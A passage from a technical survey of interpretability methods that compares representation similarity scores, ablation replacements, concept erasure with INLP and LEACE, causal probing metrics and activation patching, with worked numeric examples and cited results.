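where ρ is the share of inputs left in place, *m* is the average of their activations, and *x* stands for any activation in the original. *D* is an effective number of dimensions: the squared sum of the variances along the principal components, divided by the sum of their squares.

For example, suppose a layer has 100 independent units, each with a variance of 1. Unit 1 is +1 for half of the inputs and −1 for the rest, the other 99 hold noise, and the network outputs the sign of unit 1. Raising unit 1 from 1 to 1 + *c* on the positive inputs changes no outputs, but CKA falls towards 1 × 1/100 × 10 = 0.1 as *c* grows, because ρ is ½, ‖*m*‖² is 1, and both the average of ‖*x*‖² and *D* are 100. Raising unit 1 from 1 to just 21 lowers CKA to 0.18.

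The same thing happened with activations from a nine-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Davari and colleagues shifted the activations of one class in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA fell to nearly 0, although a single linear classifier could still classify both the original and shifted activations with over 90 per cent accuracy. Moving the activation of one image out of 10,000 also lowered CKA drastically, but only when the move was large.

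They then altered whole networks. They took a classifier with 85.9 per cent accuracy and trained it further to keep its outputs while moving the CKA values between its layers towards chosen targets. Accuracy was 85.5 per cent after they raised all the values and 85.4 per cent after they lowered them. They could also make the grid of values form a picture of a Christmas tree or a carrot while losing less than one percentage point of accuracy. In one altered network they inspected, a group of activations from a single class had moved away from the rest, much as in the theorem.

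Davari and colleagues deliberately searched for these networks, and they say they do not mean to cast doubt on CKA in general, since some of the problematic shifts may not arise in many applications. Their results show that a low CKA is not enough to infer a difference in function. Finding out how often ordinary training produces such mismatches would require tests on networks that nobody has tuned to change the score.

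### Deleting units from a working network

Hayne, Jung and Carter (2024), in *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?*, come closest to testing causal use. They deleted groups of units from the linear layers of image classifiers and measured the damaged network's performance, which depends on the information its later layers use. They also measured linear decodability, which depends on the information still available in the layer.

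These outcomes can differ greatly. In the two-unit network of the previous section, deleting unit 2 lowers the accuracy of the best probe for *z* from 100 to 84 per cent but changes no outputs. Deleting unit 1 leaves that accuracy at 100 per cent, but the network's output no longer depends on its input.

Every score that Hayne and colleagues tested was more sensitive to decodability than to network performance. Procrustes distance and CKA did better on average than the versions of CCA, but their advantage was smaller when the outcome was performance. This is better evidence than the drop in Ding and colleagues' table because it compares the two outcomes under the same kind of damage.

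### Comparing many models at once

The broadest test so far is the *ReSi* benchmark (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024). It evaluates 24 scores with six tests on 14 architectures that process graphs, text or images. Some tests correlate a score with differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. Others check whether a score can distinguish groups of networks trained differently, or recover the order of a network's layers.

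No score did well everywhere. Averaged over the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Even within one domain, a score's performance depends on the measure of function. Among BERT networks trained to classify sentiment, CKA correlated at 0.48 with differences in the networks' output probabilities but at −0.06 with differences in their accuracy. For PWCCA, the figures were −0.32 and −0.33, so networks that were more alike by this score tended to behave less alike.

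One ReSi test checks whether alignment scores can distinguish networks that rely on a feature to different degrees. The researchers planted an artificial feature in the training data that always indicated the correct label for some networks and did so less reliably for others, so the networks came to depend on it to different degrees. CKA separated the groups perfectly for ResNet18, an image classifier. For BERT, its result was 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the best of the 24 alignment scores reached only 0.64. An alignment score can therefore reflect a difference in what networks rely on if that difference also changes the layer's activations enough. But the researchers already knew which networks relied on the planted feature, and they could not have used the scores to identify which directions carried it.

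The most favourable results for alignment scores come from Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, which compared 19 vision models on 20 image datasets. For each model and dataset, they trained a linear readout on the activations, usually from the second-to-last layer. They measured the behavioural similarity of each pair of models by comparing the readouts' answers, including which mistakes they made, and correlated it with each alignment score across pairs.

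| Score | Average correlation with behavioural similarity |
|---|---|
| Procrustes distance | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

The gap between CKA and CCA is large and agrees with what Hayne and colleagues found on average. Researchers who must use a single score as a proxy for behaviour have good reason to prefer Procrustes distance or CKA.

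However, the absolute figures deserve less weight for two reasons. First, the study measured behaviour through newly trained linear readouts, and Harvey and colleagues showed that CKA is itself an average agreement between linear readouts, so some correlation was expected. Second, the set included untrained versions of four models. Procrustes distance and the behavioural measures both separated trained from untrained models far better than CCA did, so part of the correlation may reflect this broad difference. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that another kind of readout could give different results.

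### Equal CKA, different organisation

Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, tested whether alignment scores reflect a difference they had built into their networks. They trained small convolutional networks to classify MNIST handwritten digits. In each network, a hidden layer of 800 units feeds the ten outputs directly. Twenty networks were trained in the ordinary way, and another twenty with an added penalty that pulled together the responses of units with the same preferred digit. The penalty turned many units into specialists for one digit. Both groups classified more than 98 per cent of test images correctly.

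| Measure | Ordinary training | With the penalty | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA with ordinary networks | 0.976 | 0.976 | No |
| RSA with ordinary networks | 0.958 | 0.961 | No |
| Procrustes similarity with ordinary networks | 0.950 | 0.941 | No |
| Similarity in the organisation of units | 0.958 | 0.502 | Yes |
| Spread of attribution over hidden units (entropy) | 5.919 | 5.756 | Yes |
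| Accuracy on strongly blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% | Yes |

The measure in the fourth row treats each unit as a point, placed according to its responses to the images, and compares the shapes of the two clouds of units using the Gromov–Wasserstein distance. Rotating the activations leaves CKA unchanged, so CKA does not depend on how activity is divided among units and can stay at 0.976 while the units regroup.

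The same rotation also shows a weakness in the new measure. Rotating the hidden activity and reversing the rotation in the output weights would leave every output unchanged but scramble which units respond to which digit. A difference in how units are organised therefore doesn't prove a difference in function, and Bertram and colleagues need the last two rows to argue that function differs.

The blur result is weak because the 3.6-point gap is an average over the three strongest levels of blur, and the difference was not significant at any single level. The attribution result is stronger. A unit's attribution is its activity multiplied by the size of the gradient of an output with respect to that unit, and the lower entropy means that fewer units account for most of the total for each digit. Because the hidden layer feeds the outputs directly, this product equals how much that output's raw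 score would change if the unit were silent. It does not show whether the network would then choose another digit, or what information in the unit matters.

Bertram and colleagues call their experiment causal because they manipulated training. They did not intervene on the hidden activity of the trained networks in either the attribution analysis or the blur test, and they say they do not claim to identify causal circuits. The penalty also sharpened the units' responses and changed the connections between layers, so the blur difference, if it is real, could come from any of these changes.

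### What a correlation across models supports

A correlation between a score and behaviour across many models is useful for prediction. For example, someone with a new vision model similar to the 19 that Bo and colleagues tested could use Procrustes distance to guess which of those 19 would make the same mistakes as the new one, without a theory of how any of the models work.

A correlation between alignment scores and behavioural similarity across models does not show which dimensions drive any one model, because each pair of models contributes only one number for a whole layer and one for behaviour. Suppose a hundred networks each have a layer with two units that estimate the brightness of a picture. The output depends only on unit 1, but the activity of unit 2 is ten times as large, so unit 2 accounts for about 99 per cent of the layer's variance and largely determines centred kernel alignment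 (CKA). Longer training makes both units more accurate, so networks that have trained longer are closer to the best network in both their layers and their outputs. CKA then correlates with behaviour across the hundred networks, although unit 2 has no effect on any network's output.

Training is a common cause here, just as the input was a common cause of unused activity and behaviour within a single network. Changing unit 2 in one network would reveal its role, whereas adding more networks would only make the estimate of the correlation more precise.

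In recordings from mouse retina and visual cortex, Bertram and colleagues found that a random 5 per cent of the neurons was enough to get RSA and CKA scores close to the maximum when compared with the whole population. Very different samples of neurons can therefore all score highly, so here too a high score does not show which neurons the animal depends on.

### The claim that large models converge

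The best-known claim based on alignment scores is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues proposed it in 2024 after finding that more capable models had more similar activations. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" but finds no consensus on what the models are converging to.

The answer depends heavily on the score. Gröger and colleagues found that correcting for chance weakened the trend in both CKA and Procrustes distance. For Procrustes distance, the correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.89 to 0.39. The nearest-neighbour score kept its trend. It takes the ten nearest neighbours of each input in both models and measures how far the two lists overlap. For unrelated models and 1,024 inputs, the expected overlap is 10/1,023, or about 1 per cent, at any layer width, so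 width cannot inflate this score as it inflates CKA.

Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, in which models converge on which inputs are close together but not on the distances between them. They present it as a refinement because matching the full geometry would imply matching neighbours, but not the reverse. The dispute has continued. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) describes four studies that apply different criteria and reach conflicting conclusions about the same models. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) tests agreement on relations and on distances separately, both locally and across the whole dataset.

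The evidence is a correlation across models between alignment scores and capability. It supports the claim that capable models arrange many inputs in similar ways, but it does not show that they use the arrangement in the same way, because nearest-neighbour scores, like CKA, depend only on the activations and not on the weights later applied to them. Size, training data and training objective could also raise both capability and alignment without either causing the other.

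Alignment scores also depend on the choice of inputs. Ciernik and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, computed CKA between 64 vision models on 23 image datasets. They tested whether pairs of models that were relatively similar on one dataset were also relatively similar on another. This depended strongly on the training objective. Self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, gave more consistent results than models trained on labels or captions. Architecture and size made little difference.

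The correlation between two models' representational similarity and their difference in task performance also varied by dataset. It was strong on datasets from a single domain, such as one kind of natural object, ranged widely on datasets that mix domains, and was consistently low on specialised datasets.

Networks X and Y, from the section on CCA, show how the inputs can have this effect. Their linear CKA is 0.9999 because the shared quantity *a* varies so much. If every input had the same value of *a*, only the unrelated quantities *b* and *c* would vary, and their CKA would be 0. A trend across 1,024 captioned pictures may therefore look quite different on satellite images or medical scans.

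## Removing information to see whether behaviour changes

Researchers can compute alignment scores and train probes without changing how a network runs. The simplest intervention is ablation, in which a researcher removes a unit, a direction or a subspace and measures how much the network's output changes. The next layer still takes a value from every unit, so the researcher has to replace the removed activation with another value, and the choice of replacement affects the result.

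### What to put in place of the missing activity

Three replacements for a unit's value are common: zero, its average over a set of inputs, and its value on another input chosen at random (resample ablation). The brightness network shows how they differ. Its output equals the value of unit 1, which is 2, 4 and 6 for the three pictures.

| Replacement for unit 1 | Outputs for the three pictures | Average squared change in output |
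|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0, 0, 0 | 18.7 |
| Mean | 4, 4, 4 | 2.7 |
| Resampled | 2, 4 or 6 at random for each | 5.3 |

The three replacements remove exactly the same information, since none of them depends on the picture. Zero ablation does more damage because unit 1 would only be 0 for a black picture, so the replacement also adds false information. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of the original information deletion and the addition of false information spoofing. Only deletion bears on whether the network was using the information. To keep spoofing to a minimum, they propose optimal ablation, which uses whichever constant does the least harm:

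*a*\* = the value of *a* that minimises the average loss when *a* replaces the activation on every input

In the brightness network, *a*\* is 4, the same as the mean. In a network with nonlinear steps, the two usually differ, and Li and Janson search for *a*\* by gradient descent. A random replacement unrelated to the input cannot do better than *a*\* on average, because its expected loss is an average of the losses from constant replacements.

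They compared the methods on GPT-2-small, using sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other and the model has to supply the recipient's name. For the median component, optimal ablation caused 11.1 per cent as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7 per cent as much as resample ablation and 33.0 per cent as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage measured with the standard methods therefore came from spoofing.

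*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean and resample ablation, which take their replacements from real inputs, delete only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. If every picture had a brightness of 4, mean ablation of unit 1 would leave the output unchanged, even though the output comes entirely from that unit.

Mean and resample ablation can also give different results. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains that mean ablation inserts an average activation, while resample ablation averages the effects of many real ones. Suppose a unit is +1 or −1 equally often and the next step squares it, so the result is always 1. Resampling the unit leaves the result at 1. Replacing the unit with its mean, 0, which it never takes in normal operation, changes the result to 0.

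### Neurons that prefer one class

If a unit in an image classifier responds strongly to cats and weakly to everything else, it is tempting to conclude that the network uses the unit to recognise cats. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this assumption. They scored each unit's preference for a class as

(μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

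where μ₁ is the unit's average activity for its favourite class and μ₂ its average for all the others. A unit that averages 9 for cats and 1 for other images scores 0.8. They then set units to zero one at a time and recorded how much the network's loss on test images rose.

In a small network trained on MNIST digits, the rank correlation between the strength of a unit's preference and the damage from ablating it was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so ablating units with stronger preferences tended to do less damage, mainly because of the early layers. In a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, ablating units with strong preferences did no more damage than ablating the others.

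Mean ablation did more damage than zero ablation in the CIFAR-10 networks, whereas zero ablation did more in GPT-2-small. One likely reason is that the CIFAR-10 networks use ReLUs, so an inactive unit outputs zero anyway. The choice between the two matters less for some comparisons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.80 to 0.98 between the accuracy losses from zero and mean ablation, for groups of neurons that matter to particular tasks in language models.

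Later studies found that overall performance can hide damage to specific classes. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), removing one unit barely changed overall accuracy but badly damaged accuracy on some classes. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, note that the damaged classes were not always the ones the unit preferred, and that accuracy on other classes could rise enough to cancel out the loss. They also describe a study in which removing many units together, rather than one at a time, suggested that class preference is useful after all.

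Measurement noise may also explain some of the weak correlations. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026), importance scores computed on two halves of the same data had a rank correlation of only 0.059 for single neurons, compared with 0.781 for groups of 100 neurons. Single-neuron scores this noisy cannot correlate strongly with anything. The problem is probably smaller in the image networks, which have far fewer units.

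Results for groups of units in language models are mixed. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) selected the 1 per cent of units that responded most to a grammatical phenomenon. Ablating them reduced performance by 7.61 per cent on average, compared with 1.68 per cent for random units. Mean ablation of the selected units also did more damage than mean ablation of random units. This matters because zeroing a few neurons with extreme activations can disrupt a model whatever their role, as *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) warns.

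In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result for more abstract abilities. They looked for units involved in reasoning about other people's beliefs by comparing activity on ten stories about false beliefs and ten about outdated photographs. For mathematics, they compared hard and easy sums. Zeroing the most active 1 per cent of units did not reduce accuracy significantly more than zeroing random ones. On one mathematics test, zeroing the least active units reduced accuracy the most. Zeroing the units selected with sums also impaired reasoning about beliefs more than zeroing those selected with stories. Ten stories of each kind may be too few to find the right units, and Jamaa and colleagues recommend larger sets.

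Leavitt and Morcos changed how strongly units came to prefer particular classes during training, instead of ablating units. They added a term to the training loss that penalised or rewarded the average preference score. Cutting preference by a factor of about 2.5 did not affect the accuracy of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, and cutting it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only 2 percentage points. Rewarding preference reduced accuracy. Networks can therefore do well without class-specific units, but a network that has them may still use them.

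### Removing units in every combination

Removing one unit at a time underestimates the importance of anything with a backup. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) gives an example from an image model in which certain blocks adjust their processing to the input. Freezing this adjustment in one block lowered accuracy by at most 0.23 percentage points. Freezing it in all the blocks did between a fifth and a third as much damage as disabling them would have done.

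Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, deal with backups by perturbing many combinations of units. They use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the members of a group. If *v*(*S*) is the result when only the units in *S* are intact, then

contribution of unit *i* = the average of *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)

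over all orders in which the units could join the network, where *S* holds the units that joined before *i*.

In the earlier network, unit 3 copies unit 1, the output is the sign of their sum, and no other part of the network uses unit 2. Suppose *v* is 1 if the network gives its normal outputs and 0 otherwise. Adding unit 1 increases *v* by 1 if it is added before unit 3 and by 0 if it is added after, so its contribution is ½ on average. Unit 3 also contributes ½, and unit 2 contributes 0.

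Fakhar and colleagues applied the method to the output at every time step, so that the units' contributions add up to the output. Their network had 36 recurrent units with fixed random connections and a trained linear readout, and its task was to continue a chaotic time series. Unit 32's activity was almost flat, staying between −0.0003 and 0.007, but its contribution was considerable. Three units with very similar activity made very different contributions. One contribution rose and fell with the unit's activity, another moved in the opposite direction, and the third was unrelated to the unit's activity.

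This is because a unit's contribution depends on its readout weight as well as its activity. The activity of the unit with the largest readout weight varied little, but its contribution varied a great deal. The reverse was true of the unit with the smallest weight. This pattern held in 50 repetitions. Interactions between units added further distortion, since removing one unit changes the activity of others.

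The approach requires a lot of computation. Even 36 units have about 69 billion possible combinations, so Fakhar and colleagues estimate the contributions from a sample of them. The average includes combinations with most units missing, so a Shapley value partly describes how a unit would behave in a badly damaged network.

### Erasing a property with repeated probes

A property such as part of speech rarely belongs to a few identifiable units. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) finds the directions to remove by training probes:

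1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations.
2. Remove the probe's direction from every activation. For one direction *w* of length one, this means replacing *h* with *h* − (*w*ᵀ*h*)*w*. A probe for several classes has several directions, and INLP removes them all.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until a probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.

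In the two-channel example from the section on probing, channel 1 holds signal plus noise, *s* + *d*, and channel 2 holds only the noise, *d*. This example shows why one round of INLP may not be enough. Removing the first probe's direction, (1, −1), leaves both channels equal to *s*/2 + *d*, which still contains some of the signal. If the noise is normally distributed, a second probe is right about 60 per cent of the time. Removing that probe's direction, which is proportional to (1, 1), sets both channels to zero. This removes the signal, but also the noise, which a real network might have been using for something else.

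Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to test which grammatical properties BERT uses to predict words. They erased one property at a time from the final layer, passed the edited activations to the part of BERT that predicts words, and measured its accuracy. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table gives results for input sentences that included the word BERT had to predict, so its accuracy before any removal was about 94 per cent.

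| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Most common label (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure (%) | After removing random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.00 | 11.44 | 738 | 7.05 | 12.31 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.50 | 13.22 | 585 | 12.31 | 56.47 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.34 | 31.76 | 264 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Type of name (person, place, etc.) | 93.53 | 86.09 | 133 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
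| Start of a phrase | 85.12 | 59.25 | 36 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
| End of a phrase | 83.09 | 58.51 | 22 | 94.32 | 93.86 |

A probe could detect phrase boundaries far more often than chance, but erasing them did not harm the model's performance. Across the six properties, probing accuracy did not correlate significantly with the damage from erasure (*p* = 0.871). However, six properties are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, and the damage is hard to compare between properties because the number of directions removed ranged from 22 to 738. The phrase boundaries are the best evidence that a property can be easy to decode while its linear encoding has no measurable use at that layer.

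The random control matters most for grammatical relations. Erasing them removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, which left very little information of any kind, and removing as many dimensions at random was nearly as harmful. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words BERT had to predict, both kinds of removal lowered its accuracy from 56.98 to 4.67 per cent. By their criterion, this result is not evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations.

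The evidence for part of speech is stronger. With the words hidden, erasing the 12 tags lowered accuracy to 33.28 per cent, compared with 54.55 per cent when random directions were erased. Accuracy also fell most where grammar most restricts the choice of word, from 78.01 to 4.28 per cent on conjunctions but only from 42.91 to 34.26 per cent on nouns. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "a" with "final".

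Elazar and colleagues also tested whether erasure had removed more than the property. They gave BERT the correct labels for the erased property as extra input and retrained its output stage. In the visible-word setting, accuracy rose back above 92 per cent for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 73.78 per cent. But retraining can also teach the output stage new ways to do the task, so a full recovery does not prove that the erasure was precise.

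### Linear erasure in closed form

Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), which Nora Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, replaces INLP's repeated training with a formula. The formula relies on the fact that a linear probe can have a lower loss than a constant guess only if the classes have different average activations.

To see why, suppose every class has the same average activation. The usual training losses are convex, so a linear probe's average loss on a class is at least as large as its loss at that average activation. Always giving the probe's prediction for the average activation would therefore do at least as well as the probe.

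LEACE makes the class averages equal while moving the activations as little as possible, as measured by average squared distance. For a property with two classes and centred activations, it replaces *h* with

*h* − *a*(*w*ᵀ*h*)

where *w* holds the weights of the least-squares probe and *a* is the activation pattern of Haufe and colleagues. INLP subtracts activity along the probe's own weights, whereas LEACE subtracts it along the direction in which the classes differ. In the two-channel example, *w* = (1, −1), *a* = (1, 0) and *w*ᵀ*h* = *s*, so (*s* + *d*, *d*) becomes (*d*, *d*). The signal is gone and the noise is intact.

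The guarantee holds exactly for the data used to calculate the averages and covariances, and approximately for new data of the same kind. It covers a probe's loss but not its accuracy. For example, if a unit takes the values −1, −1 and 2 for one class and 1, 1 and −2 for the other, both classes average 0, but a cut-off at 0 still classifies four of the six values correctly.

### Why removal can hide or exaggerate causal use

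Linear erasure can hide a network's causal use of information by leaving that information in a nonlinear form. Suppose a unit is +1 or −1 when the subject of a sentence is singular and +3 or −3 when it is plural, with both signs equally common. Both averages are 0, so LEACE does not change the unit, but two ReLUs in the next layer can compute its absolute value and recover whether the subject is singular or plural. Elazar and colleagues found signs of this in BERT. After they erased part of speech from any of the first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered it with accuracy only 5.72 to 12.69 points below normal.

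Erasing one property can damage others correlated with it, which makes the network seem to rely on the erased property more than it does. In ordinary sentences, the subject and a nearby noun often have the same grammatical number, so a probe for one may partly rely on the other, and erasing the probe's directions then damages both. If the network uses only the nearby noun's number, its output will still change, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that it uses the subject's. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) for the finding that such damage may account for most of an intervention's effect. LEACE does not solve this problem, because it has to remove every difference between the class averages, including differences that come from a correlated property.

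Later components can also compensate for a removal, so behaviour may change little even when the model normally uses the removed information. Researchers call this self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024) found it in language models of several families and sizes when they ablated single attention heads, the components that move information between token positions. The compensation was incomplete and varied between prompts. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) describes bilingual models whose later layers recover from damage to early ones.

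Normalisation alone can produce some self-repair. Suppose a model divides the activation (3, 4) by its length, 5, and adds the two resulting entries to get a score of 1.4. The second entry contributes 57 per cent of that score. Removing it before normalisation leaves (3, 0), which has a length of 3, so the score becomes 1. The score falls by only 29 per cent because the first entry is now divided by 3 instead of 5.

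These errors can occur together and partly cancel out. A small effect may therefore occur because the network does not use the property, because the erasure was incomplete, or because the network compensated for the loss. Comparing the result with the effect of removing random directions cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Measuring how well an intervention works

Elazar and colleagues write that an erasure should remove the target property completely and leave everything else intact. Canby and colleagues turn these two aims into scores called completeness and selectivity. Hewitt and Liang use the word "selectivity" for an unrelated measure of probes.

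To calculate the scores, they train separate validation probes on unedited activations and apply them to edited ones. Each probe gives a probability for every value of a property. The distance between two sets of probabilities is half the sum of their absolute differences, rescaled so that the largest possible distance is 1:

completeness = 1 − distance(target prediction after the edit, intended prediction)

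selectivity = 1 − distance(prediction for another property after the edit, the same prediction before it)

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

The intended prediction depends on the type of intervention. After an edit meant to change a singular subject to a plural one, the probe should be certain of "plural", whereas after an edit meant to remove number altogether, it should give each value a probability of one half. If the probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9 for the edit to plural but only 0.2 for the removal. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so an edit that changes nothing cannot score well just by being selective.

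Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT with phrases such as "the boy with the keys", after which the model has to choose between "locks" and "lock". The target property was the grammatical number of the subject, and the other property was the grammatical number of the noun just before the verb. INLP and RLACE remove a property. AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP but moves each activation to the other side of the probes' decision boundaries. The remaining three methods use the gradient of a nonlinear probe to move the activation towards the opposite value of the property.

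| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Writes in the opposite value, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Writes in the opposite value, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Writes in the opposite value, nonlinear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Writes in the opposite value, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Removes the property, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
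| RLACE | Removes the property, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

These results are for BERT's final layer, with each method at its most reliable setting. The nonlinear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. The removal methods were the least reliable in nearly every layer, and no method was reliable in every layer.

Part of the gap may come from how completeness is defined. Canby and colleagues point out that no English sentence has a subject without number, so the validation probes were not trained on activations like the ones that removal produces. A probe could respond to such activations with confident predictions that are right only half the time. The removal would then get a low completeness score even though the probe's predictions carried no information about number. Edits that replace the value with its opposite avoid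 this problem because sentences with the opposite value exist.

The more reliable methods also changed BERT's choice of verb more often, which Canby and colleagues take as support for their measure. Some of this difference is expected. Perfectly removing information about grammatical number should bring BERT's accuracy down to chance, near 50 per cent, whereas switching the number to its opposite should make BERT choose the wrong verb almost every time.

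Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, applied the same measures to two newer models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M. Their own method makes the edit without a probe, by following the gradient that raises the model's score for the desired verb and lowers that of the original one. On agreement sentences from the same collection, its reliability was 0.87 for Llama and 0.89 for Pythia. AlterRep scored 0.77 and 0.49, so its success with BERT did not fully carry over to either model. FGSM and PGD scored between 0.42 and 0.61.

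The main comparison includes no removal method and covers only the final layer, so it is still unclear whether removal works better in these models than in BERT. The new method's high scores are weak evidence that the models use grammatical number. At the final layer, the method's gradient is the difference between the output weights for the two verbs, so a large enough step in that direction will make the desired verb more probable than the other even if the model has no representation of number.

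## Swapping activations between inputs

In activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, the researcher replaces an activation with the one the same network computes for a second input. Ablation and erasure test what a network does without some piece of information, whereas patching gives it different information. The choice of second input determines which information changes, and each inserted activation is one the network itself produces.

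### Patching with one pair of prompts

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The second prompt is "The Louvre is in", which should give "Paris". The input that supplies the activation is the source, and the input that receives it is the base. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the source, "The Louvre is in", and store the activation at one layer and token position.
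2. Run the model on the base, "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
3. Run the base again, but overwrite the activation at that layer and position with the stored one. Let the model compute everything afterwards as usual.
4. Measure how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".

A common measure is the logit difference *z*, the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Suppose *z* is −6 for the base, 4 for the source and −1 for the patched run. The patch has then moved *z* by 5, half the difference between the base and the source.

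The two prompts have the same language, grammar and question, so this patch can only find activations that differ with the landmark. Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would test where the model represents the language of the prompt. Ablating the same activation would remove all of this information at once. But patching misses anything that works the same way for both prompts, such as a component that makes the model answer with the name of a place.

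A rise in *z* is also ambiguous, because either "Paris" has gained or "Rome" has lost. The unpatched model strongly favours "Rome", so a patch that merely damages the model can raise *z* by making its predictions less certain overall. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the two answers separately.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

The total effect of the input is the change in *z* when the whole prompt changes from base to source, here 4 − (−6) = 10. The part of it that passes through the patched location is the indirect effect:

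indirect effect = *z*(base, with the source's activation) − *z*(base) = −1 − (−6) = 5

The direct effect comes from changing the prompt while holding the location at its original value:

direct effect = *z*(source, with the base's activation) − *z*(base)

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, took these definitions from the study of treatments. A drug may cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which affects their health. The drug's effect on health through the aspirin is indirect, and its effect by any other route is direct. In a language model, the prompt corresponds to the drug and an activation corresponds to the aspirin.

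Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a ratio of about 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. The total effect, measured as the proportional change in this ratio, was about 93. In a related test with pronouns, they patched the attention weights of GPT-2-small, which determine how much each head reads from each position. Patching 10 of the 144 heads had as large an indirect effect as patching all of them.

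Patching every position of one layer guarantees an indirect effect as large as the total effect, because the later layers receive exactly what they would receive in the source run and so produce the source's output. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove this in *Whose Effect Is It?* and show that it also holds for patching the last position after the final layer. Success in either case is therefore no evidence about the mechanism. Patching smaller locations is more informative. In one of their examples, two versions of a film review differ in an adjective and a verb, and patching either word's position at an early layer moved the output about half as far as patching the whole layer.

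### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

If the behaviour of interest is the answer "Paris", activations can be patched in either direction. Copying an activation from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying the Colosseum activation into the Louvre run tests whether the Louvre activation is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda use two simple circuits to show that the two tests can give different results. Let *a* and *b* be components that both equal 1 in the Louvre run and 0 in the Colosseum run, and let an output of 1 mean "Paris".

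| The output is 1 if | Output after restoring *a* alone | Output after breaking *a* alone | Role of *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* or *b* is 1 | 1 | 1 | Sufficient, not necessary |
| *a* and *b* are both 1 | 0 | 0 | Necessary, not sufficient |

Researchers who only try to break the behaviour will miss both components of the "or" circuit, which is how a network with a backup is structured. If they only try to restore the behaviour, they will miss both components of the "and" circuit.

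Restoring measures the indirect effect, while breaking measures the total effect minus the direct effect. The two measurements are equal only if the direct and indirect effects add up to the total, which they don't in either circuit. The total effect of *a* is 1 in both circuits, but its direct and indirect effects are both 1 in the "or" circuit and both 0 in the "and" circuit. Vig and colleagues found that the effects did roughly add up in GPT-2, which surprised them because the model is nonlinear.

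A patched activation can also be sufficient to restore a behaviour without being the whole mechanism, since it may already contain the results of earlier steps. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron's activation alone brings back "Prize" because the stored value already reflects the head's output, even though breaking the head would also have stopped the behaviour.

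### Predicting the result of a swap

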